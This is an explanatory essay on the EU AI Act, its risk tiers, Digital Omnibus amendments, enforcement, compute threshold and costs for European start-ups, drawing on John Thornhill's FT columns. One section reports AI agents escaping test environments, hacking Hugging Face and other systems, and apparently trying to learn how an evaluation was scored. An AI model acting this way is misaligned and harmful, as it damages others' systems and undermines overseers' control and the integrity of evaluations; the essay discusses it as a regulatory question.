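# John Thornhill on the EU AI Act and European AI Regulation

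## John Thornhill and how the AI Act works

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the *Financial Times* (FT), where he writes a weekly column on technology, and the founder of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. He has written about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and EU lawmakers adopted in 2024. The EU passed it before Europe had a large AI industry and before most of the harms it addresses had appeared. The debate over regulating this early is mainly about whether it makes AI safer and whether it holds European companies back.

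Thornhill joined the FT in 1989, according to the podcast Media Focus, and was its Moscow correspondent in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed. KPMG's short biography, *John Thornhill*, lists his other posts, including Paris bureau chief, Europe editor, Asia editor, news editor and deputy editor. He moved from deputy editor to innovation editor in January 2016, as Tinworth (2016) reported in *The FT gets an innovation editor*.

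Thornhill later founded the site Sifted with Caspar Woolley, the founder of the taxi app Hailo. Woolley became chief executive and Thornhill became editorial director. According to Press Gazette, the FT's chief executive, John Ridding, had promised Thornhill the newspaper's support if he could build a business model and attract outside investment. Sifted must meet the newspaper's standards under a licensing agreement, and it describes itself as "backed by" the FT. Thornhill's speaker page for Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, still lists him as innovation editor of the FT and founder and editorial director of Sifted. The site covers the young companies whose prospects are at issue in the dispute over the AI Act.

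Thornhill gives his views on Europe's rules in his FT columns, including one from June 2026 that is relevant to European start-ups. The EU's own texts are the authority on most questions about how the AI Act works.

### A product-safety law for software

A company that sells lifts or toys in the EU must first establish that they meet legal safety requirements, then put the CE marking on them. National authorities police the market afterwards. The AI Act extends this system to software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the main definitions. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system professionally. A "conformity assessment" demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the requirements.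 Most of the obligations fall on the provider, wherever it has its headquarters, as long as it supplies the EU market.

The Act does not cover purely military and national-security systems, private use, or research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exemption for pre-market work does not include tests in real-world conditions.

Duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk:

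- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright. Social scoring is one, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial-recognition databases is another.
- **High risk.** Providers may sell these systems, but only after meeting strict requirements. Some are safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as the AI in a surgical robot; Annex I of the Act lists those laws. Others serve sensitive purposes that Annex III lists, such as credit scoring, exam marking and the sorting of CVs.
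- **Transparency risk.** A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Spam filters and AI in video games carry no new duties. The Commission puts the vast majority of systems now in use in Europe at this level.

Sorting AI systems by purpose works badly for a model that can write code, draft contracts and answer medical questions. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which negotiators called foundation models and fought hard over in 2023. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of systemic-risk models, which the law identifies partly by a threshold of computing power, must also assess and reduce the dangers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August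 2* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

Article 99 of the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. The limit is the higher figure in each pair for large companies and the lower figure for small ones. Under a separate article, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

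### One hiring tool, from classification to use

Suppose a company sells software that compares job applicants' CVs with a job description or with records of earlier hires, then returns a score for each person and a list of the top five. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies such a tool as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. The Commission reasons that recruiters use the scores as a primary input to their decisions, and that the ranking could push down or exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

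Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a recruitment tool's classification does not change merely because a human recruiter has the last word, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains. Article 6(3) does exempt tools that do not materially influence the decision. The Commission's examples include programs that schedule interviews, confirm a lawyer's bar membership or file CVs in a searchable database. A provider that relies on the exemption must still write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the results to nobody else falls outside the category altogether.

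Our ranking tool gets no exemption, so its maker will have to do the following before selling it:

- assess the risks and reduce them
- use training data good enough to limit discriminatory results
- build in logging, so that an investigator can trace a result
- write technical documentation for the authorities and clear information for employers
- design the tool so that people can oversee it
- reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

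Checking for bias can require data on ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act lets the maker process such data if no other data, including synthetic data, would be adequate, and the maker must delete it after correcting the bias.

The maker then carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require an outside assessor. The CE marking on a hiring tool is thus the maker's own declaration, and an employer can start using the tool before anyone outside the maker's company has examined it. The public's protection depends heavily on the maker's duties after the sale to monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents. Such incidents include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, even without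 physical injury, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool could qualify.

The employer has its own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. It must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, manage the data it feeds in, monitor the results and keep the logs for at least six months. If it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, it must notify the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants when it uses the tool to help make decisions about them, and alert the maker and the authorities if it finds a risk.

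These high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, and even then they will not cover every tool. If the maker has lawfully put even one copy of a tool on the EU market before that date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until the design changes significantly. Recruitment software changes often, so many products may soon lose this exemption, but that depends on which changes the authorities regard as significant.

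### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the European Union's chronology. Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023 in closed negotiations known as a trilogue. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 21 May, according to the Austrian regulator RTR. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the following three years.

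The high-risk rules did not start on schedule. They depend on technical standards that turn phrases like "appropriate human oversight" into requirements that engineers can build to and inspectors can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC did not deliver these standards by August 2025, as the European Commission had requested. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would check compliance. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package whose AI part delays and simplifies the Act. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament approved it on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

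| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on "nudification" and child-abuse imagery; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
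| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the part of the Act that most resembles product-safety law will not apply for another year.

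Besides moving dates, the Omnibus changed some of the Act's rules. Employers and AI companies, which previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, must now take measures to support it but need not guarantee any particular level. Machinery has moved from the Act's main high-risk regime to its own sectoral law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, gain some of the concessions that smaller firms already had, including simplified technical documentation and, except for banned practices, the lower ceiling on fines.

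Other changes made the law stricter. The ninth ban, in force since 2 December, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if its app is built to produce such material, or if its general image generator can foreseeably and repeatably produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

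### Who enforces it

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, including the rules for our hiring tool. They gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can start in practice only once a member state has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

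The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models. Their providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to correct faults and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

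The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and to those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a leading AI laboratory sold a CV-ranking service based on its own model, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise it. For such systems, the Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, and the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies.

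The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when these broad powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure. The Commission also plans to pay for more outside capacity to evaluate models before they reach the European market, and expects it to be running by 2027.

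## Whether the rules make AI safer

It is too early to measure whether the AI Act makes AI safer. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026. The main argument so far has been about whether the law should regulate only the uses of AI or also the models themselves.

### Thornhill's 2023 column

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the FT published a column called *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. A repost on Today in the Markets has no byline but describes the writer as the founder of Sifted, which suggests that Thornhill wrote it. The column is about a quarrel between two groups of researchers. One group feared that people would lose control of very capable AI, and more than 27,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month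 halt to work on the most advanced models. The other group, which included Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought this fear distracted from existing harms, such as the concentration of corporate power and the pollution of public information.

Thornhill took both concerns seriously but treated them separately. For the immediate harms, he wanted every regulator to consider how AI might affect its field, enforce existing law on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and consider whether that law needed updating. For the longer-term danger, he backed a proposal by the investor Ian Hogarth for an international agency, modelled on the Cern physics laboratory, to research artificial general intelligence in place of competing companies. Thornhill called this "a smart idea" but admitted it was hard to see how governments could create one quickly. He also thought it "madness" to rely on profit-driven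 companies alone to protect society.

Neither proposal requires a law like the AI Act, and the column does not mention the Act. The column is therefore only indirect evidence of where he would stand in the dispute that broke out later that year.

### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose and had no separate rules for foundation models. Parliament's June 2023 text added them. Suppliers of foundation models of any size would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, criticised a draft of the Act for being too strict with small developers and proposed concentrating on models above certain thresholds of capability and risk.

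By October the negotiators were working on a tiered plan of roughly this kind, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected it. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without sanctions, and wanted binding law to apply to the uses of AI. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, called this a "last-minute proposal". Kelly reported in *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* that the trade association DigitalEurope welcomed an agreement along these lines and said the Act should keep to high-risk uses and need not regulate every new technology.

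The deal of 9 December kept the tiers, made the duties binding and gave codes of practice a weaker role. A company can follow a code to show that it complies, but the duties bind it whether or not it signs. The EU published the code in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright and public safety, according to *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems* (Satariano, 2025).

Some of the Act's own drafters disliked the way it was finished. Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's draft, said in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

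### Uses or models

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French model developer Mistral, argued that AI law should govern what people do with a model. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, which people use to write both games and malware. The law deals with the malware, not the language. Mistral stood to gain from this position, but the argument has merit. The same model may be harmless when it summarises a meeting and harmful when it ranks job applicants, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* also points out that product-safety regulation works for products with a single purpose. Since the Act is designed as product-safety regulation, it is better suited to governing uses, as Mensch proposed, than models.

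Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, replied that exempting the models would shift the burden to the companies that build on them. Suppose, for example, that the maker of the hiring tool builds it on a model licensed from a large laboratory. The maker must limit discriminatory results, but it did not choose the model's training data and probably cannot inspect that data. It can test the finished tool and add filters. But if the bias comes from the model, the laboratory is better placed to correct it, and one correction would help every company that uses the model.

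Hacker's argument is stronger where a fault lies in the model itself. The comparison with C also fails for the most capable models, which, unlike C, can teach someone how to break into a network. A law on uses also has gaps. Verfassungsblog (2024) warned that exceptions in the final text could let dangerous systems escape the high-risk rules.

Thornhill's column partly supports both sides. He advises that existing regulators deal with AI's immediate harms in their own fields, which is close to Mensch's position. He is much further from Mensch on the most advanced models. A code of conduct without sanctions leaves safety largely to the companies, which he called madness.

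### The computing threshold

To decide which models would carry the extra duties, the negotiators chose a measure of size. Under Article 51 of the Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

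Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the operations training takes for each parameter and token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error.

Take two models, each trained on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens:

| Parameters | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24, below the threshold |
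| 200 billion | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold |

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 167 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer doubled the training text to 20 trillion tokens.

Training computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities require a trained model. But it is only loosely related to danger. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason, which adds nothing to the training total.

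DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, fell below the threshold even though it competed with the best American systems of its time. The Chinese company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Thornhill wrote that Chinese companies favour smaller, cheaper and "arguably less safe" models that other developers can readily adapt, in *The US may be running the wrong AI race*, an FT column listed under his name and dated 5 December 2025 in *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025). He was writing about competition between the United States and China and did not discuss the EU's threshold, but if he is right about safety, a test based on size will miss some of the models that deserve attention.

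The threshold can also cover too many models. Days after the December deal, a guest author at Tech.eu (2023) asked what would happen once the next generation of models used more computing power. Because the threshold is fixed, it covers more models each year, including some no longer near the frontier.

The Act has remedies for both errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold itself. The threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter if the AI Office has enough staff to examine individual models closely. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, questioned whether the law could be enforced and how well it would keep up with the technology.

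### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

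The Hugging Face attack is a serious problem for the view that the law should regulate only how AI is used. It happened during OpenAI's own testing, so there was no customer and no high-risk use to regulate. Laws against hacking might apply afterwards, but they would not have required OpenAI to assess the danger in advance. The AI Act does require providers of systemic-risk models to do this. Those duties took effect in August 2025 and did not prevent the attack, although the Commission could not yet enforce them at the time.

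The rules may not cover such testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to it, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. However, the exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, a limit that was already in a draft Bjarnason quoted in *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The agents attacked a real company's systems, but OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated and could argue that it did not intend to run a real-world test.

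The Commission could reply in at least two ways. If a model was already on the market when the agents ran, the exemption for pre-market work should not protect its provider. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, providers of systemic-risk models should also manage risks over a model's entire life cycle, which plausibly includes the period before release. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a company will have to assess the dangers of the models it sells, but the Act will not cover a more powerful model it is still testing.

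## Whether the rules hold back European start-ups

Nobody can yet measure what the AI Act costs European start-ups, because its most expensive duties, those for high-risk systems, do not yet apply. Surveys and funding data suggest that scarce capital and a divided market hold these companies back more than AI rules do, although compliance costs will burden the smallest ones most. Thornhill also focuses mainly on capital and the single market in his columns on European technology.

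### The June 2026 column

On 3 June 2026 the Commission published its tech sovereignty package, a set of proposals to expand European computing, chips and open-source technology. Two days later, in the FT column *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles* (2026), Thornhill welcomed the package as a move "from defensive regulation to creative innovation". The column is not a verdict on the AI Act, because it does not name the Act and "defensive regulation" could equally mean the EU's laws on privacy or online platforms.

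Thornhill writes that Europe depends on American technology in many areas and would lose an open fight with Washington, so he was glad the Commission had not started one. He also sees strengths. Europe is still a net exporter of industrial goods, and it is strong in materials science, pharmaceuticals and robotics, which could all gain from AI. It has thousands of world-class researchers, and more of them are founding companies. It also has plenty of private capital, but too little reaches companies that are trying to grow. The Commission is putting money into a €5bn Scaleup Europe Fund, run by the Swedish investment firm EQT, and Thornhill wants Europe's big institutional investors to invest too.

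Thornhill approves of the package's reliance on private investment and considers its support for open-source technology the most novel part. Anyone may inspect, use and adapt open-source software. He expects this to speed up the adoption of AI across industries, and thinks it may reduce the €264bn a year that Europe spends on proprietary IT, most of it American.

His remedies are a deeper single market, a capital markets union that would make it easier for savings in one member state to finance companies in another, and more preference for European suppliers when public bodies buy technology. The EU could adopt all three without amending the AI Act.

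### What the package would change

The package concentrates on cloud computing and chips, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU launches major tech push to break US and China dependence*. Its centrepiece is a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. It would make public buyers weigh criteria other than price and introduce a four-tier assessment of sovereignty risk for state tenders in sensitive sectors such as defence and banking, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU takes bold step on path to tech sovereignty*. A separate strategy would use procurement guidance to steer public administrations towards open-source tools, The Record reported. Parliament and the Council must approve the legislative proposals before they take effect.

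Thornhill's contrast between regulation and innovation is therefore too simple. The Cloud and AI Development Act is also regulation, but it is meant to create customers for European suppliers rather than to prevent harm. It might help a start-up that runs its own data centres win government contracts, while making them harder to get for one that builds its product on an American cloud service.

According to CEPA, American technology groups called the plans protectionist, while Eurostack, which campaigns for European digital infrastructure, found them too timid. One EU official welcomed the package as "Tech Liberation Day", but Sterling (2026) judged in the Reuters analysis *Europe's tech 'liberation day'?* that real independence from the big American companies was still some way off.

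### Three figures behind the optimism

The column cites a claim by Built in Europe, a campaign by the venture capital firm Balderton and more than 100 founders, that the technology sector grew from 4% of European GDP in 2015 to 15% last year. The campaign's press release, Balderton's *Revolut, Mistral AI, Wayve and more than 100 other European founders*, credits the figures to Atomico, another venture capital firm. But Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025) gives the 4% for 2016.

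The bigger problem is that the percentage compares the combined value of companies with GDP, which is what an economy produces in a year. The report's launch announcement, as published by Capital Riesgo, describes a sector "worth nearly $4 trillion—15% of GDP". The ratio may be useful, but the $4tn is not part of GDP. The chipmaker Nvidia was worth $4.5tn in November 2025, according to an FT column republished by The Irish Times as *Europe's tech sector is evolving fast. Is it fast enough?* (2025). By Atomico's method, Nvidia alone would make up about 15% of the American economy.

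The figure shows that investors value European technology companies much more highly than they did a decade ago, not that the sector produces 15% of Europe's output. Thornhill repeated it without explaining this, and his own publication, Sifted, presented it as the sector's growing contribution to GDP in *10 key findings from Atomico's State of European Tech report* (2025).

Thornhill also points to three AI start-ups that together raised $2.8bn in seed rounds, usually a company's first substantial outside investment. AMI Labs is in Paris, but Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence are in London. Thornhill counts the UK as part of Europe, so the example fits his argument about European ambition. It is weaker evidence about the effect of EU rules, since two of the three companies are based outside the EU.

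The third figure is the package's target of mobilising about €200bn, mostly from private investors, to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years. That is about €29bn a year, or $33bn at $1.16 to the euro. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $740bn between them in 2026 alone, according to *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026):

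| | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| EU data-centre target, average per year | about $33bn |
| Four American companies, 2026 | about $740bn |

The four companies plan to spend about 22 times the EU's annual figure, and at that rate they would spend the whole €200bn in less than four months. The American total is worldwide and includes some spending unrelated to AI, and part of it may pay for data centres in Europe, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain. Thornhill wrote that American spending dwarfs Europe's.

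### His earlier columns on European technology

Thornhill was writing about a distinct European path before the AI Act. The FT published his column *There is a "third way" for Europe to navigate the digital world* in about 2018.

In another column, written from the Slush conference in late 2024, Thornhill reported that 13,000 people in the technology sector had signed a petition for "EU Inc", a single corporate form that would let a founder set up a European company rather than a Finnish or French one. The petition was about red tape in company law, not AI safeguards. He also cited the Finnish start-up Silo AI, which had sold itself to the American chipmaker AMD for $665mn to speed up its expansion. He warned that "even Helsinki risks becoming the new Venice" without more European investment in new technologies.

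Thornhill argued in a later column, *Europe's start-ups are using AI to reimagine business models*, that Europe could compete with the United States in applying AI. If he is right, the high-risk rules matter more to European start-ups than the rules for general-purpose models. Few European companies train models large enough to pose systemic risk, but many could sell software for hiring, lending or education, which the high-risk rules cover.

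A November 2025 FT column, republished by The Irish Times, makes a similar argument to Thornhill's, but it appeared without a byline and so cannot be attributed to him. It mentions the plan to delay parts of the AI Act, then argues that politicians must go much further by deepening the single market, increasing growth capital, attracting AI researchers and tolerating more risk.

### What compliance might cost

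Suppose a start-up spends €170,000 on the hiring tool described earlier. The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system of that value, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the tool's cost.

The much larger expense is a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study supporting the Commission's assessment, estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A large software company may already have most of these procedures and can spread the cost over dozens of products, but a start-up with one product could spend more on the procedures than on the product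 itself.

These forecasts predate the final text of the Act, which now gives smaller companies some relief, such as simplified documentation. But the basic problem remains that much of the cost is the same however many customers a company has.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) measured how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, affected company profits. It compared companies with different levels of exposure to EU markets, before and after the law took effect. Profits fell by about 8% on average at the exposed companies and by nearly twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The AI Act is narrower than the GDPR, which applies to almost any business that handles personal data, so the Act's average effect is likely to be smaller. But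 it could well also hurt small companies more than large ones.

Surveys about the AI Act itself are less informative. Reinvantage reports that three-quarters of European venture capitalists expect the Act to make European AI less competitive and that half of the AI start-ups surveyed expect slower innovation. These proportions match those in the *AI Act Impact Survey*, which the German organisation appliedAI and several European AI associations published in December 2022. That survey covered 113 start-ups but only 15 investors, so "three-quarters" of the investors means 11. The respondents were also judging a draft, a year before negotiators agreed on the final rules. Reinvantage adds that start-ups developing high-risk AI must undergo third-party audits, but the Act doesn't require these for most of the uses in Annex III, including our hiring tool.

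Uncertainty about the law also burdens start-ups. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, told the FT that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product when it constantly evolves, according to his firm's notice *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI*. A start-up that updates its software every week must work out which updates are significant enough to bring new legal duties, and the late technical standards made planning even harder.

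The exemption for tools already on the market may also favour established companies, because a start-up that launches a rival hiring tool in 2028 must meet the high-risk requirements from its first sale.

### Capital and the divided market

When Atomico asked people in European technology to choose the three biggest regulatory barriers to starting or expanding a company, "data and AI regulation" came fifth of 14, behind market fragmentation, taxation, access to capital markets and employment law. More than 2,500 founders, investors, advisers and start-up employees took part in the wider survey, according to Sifted. The ranking reflects opinions rather than measured costs, and the category combines the AI Act with privacy law. Respondents came from the whole technology sector, so AI companies might rank the Act higher. Regulation in general is unpopular, with 70% of the founders calling Europe's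 operating environment too restrictive.

Founders' reasons for moving abroad support the same conclusion. In the same survey, 15% of founders had moved their headquarters to another country, and 57% of these had gone to the United States. About half of those who moved cited access to capital as their main reason, and around 40% said customers were a big consideration.

Funding data confirm that money is much scarcer in Europe. The European Investment Fund, an EU-backed investor, compares late-stage venture capital on the two continents in EIF's *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026). Atomico has figures for AI companies, pension funds and public buyers:

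| | Europe | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage venture capital per year | €15bn | €85bn | EIF |
| Funding for AI companies, 2025 | $14bn | $146bn | Atomico |
| Share of pension-fund assets in venture capital, 2024 | 0.009% | 0.028% | Atomico |
| Share of public procurement aimed at innovation | 9% | 20% | Atomico |

Even if the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Thornhill praises, invested all €5bn in one year, it would close only about 7% of that year's €70bn gap in late-stage funding. Companies that train AI models spend much of their money on chips and data centres, so a shortage of capital also leaves them short of computing power.

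Mistral warned during the 2023 negotiations that the Act could hurt European developers. In September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, it raised €1.7bn, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The Act did not stop Mistral from raising a large sum, although the company might have raised more without it. Anthropic raised $13bn in the same month, and OpenAI had raised $40bn in March. Both American companies must follow the same rules when they supply their models in the EU, so the Act does not easily explain why they raised so much more.

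This argument is weaker for a small start-up. An American company can grow at home first and enter the EU once it can afford lawyers. A company that starts in the EU usually needs customers there from the beginning.

The Act also cannot have caused the American lead, which had been developing for 20 years when the law's first duties began in February 2025. The IMF (2025) reports that productivity at American technology companies has risen by nearly 40% since 2005 while stagnating at European ones, and that the American companies spend more than twice as large a share of their sales on research and development.

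Founders and investors have not clearly abandoned AI in Europe either. PitchBook found that AI companies received 35.5% of European venture capital by value in 2025. According to Atomico, the share of European AI founders who build their companies in Europe rose from 74% to 81% between 2016 and 2025. However, among experienced European founders in all fields, who are the most likely to build large companies, the share with headquarters in the United States rose from 10% to 18%.

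The two explanations also overlap. In Sifted, Kilian and Rothe cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that a third of Europe's unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1bn) had moved abroad because of both regulatory and financial concerns. Regulation can also divide a market. More than 270 digital regulators interpret EU rules separately, according to a paper by Luis Garicano, Bengt Holmström and Nicolas Petit discussed in the unsigned FT column. If national authorities disagree about whether a tool is high-risk, the AI Act could add to the fragmentation that founders already rank as their biggest problem. A single interpretation across the EU would help start-ups without weakening any safeguard.

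### The case against deregulation

Some investors defend the rules. Sten Tamkivi, a partner at the European venture fund Plural and an early executive at Skype, co-wrote a *Fortune* article arguing that the EU should cut the bureaucracy that obstructs start-ups across the single market but keep its AI safeguards. Tamkivi (2025) called the claim that weaker AI rules would promote innovation a "red herring" and said the pressure for them came from large technology companies. His view carries some weight because he invests in the kind of companies the rules supposedly harm.

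Clear rules could even help a start-up win business. A bank that buys software from a famous company can rely on that company's reputation, but it knows little about a firm of 12 people. Technical documentation, test results and a CE marking give the bank some reason to trust the smaller supplier. This benefit depends on enforcement, because a careful buyer will not trust a self-declared marking for long if nobody checks it. Evidence that customers actually pay more for compliant AI is also lacking, so for now the argument is plausible but unproven.

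Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argued that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and damage the EU's credibility as a maker of international rules. She called for more investment and European digital infrastructure, which is close to what Thornhill proposes, but she also wanted regulation of AI that has both civilian and military uses.

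Changing the rules late also puts companies that prepared on time at a commercial disadvantage. A start-up that got its hiring tool ready for August 2026 has already paid for the testing and paperwork, while a competitor that did nothing can sell without them for another 16 months.
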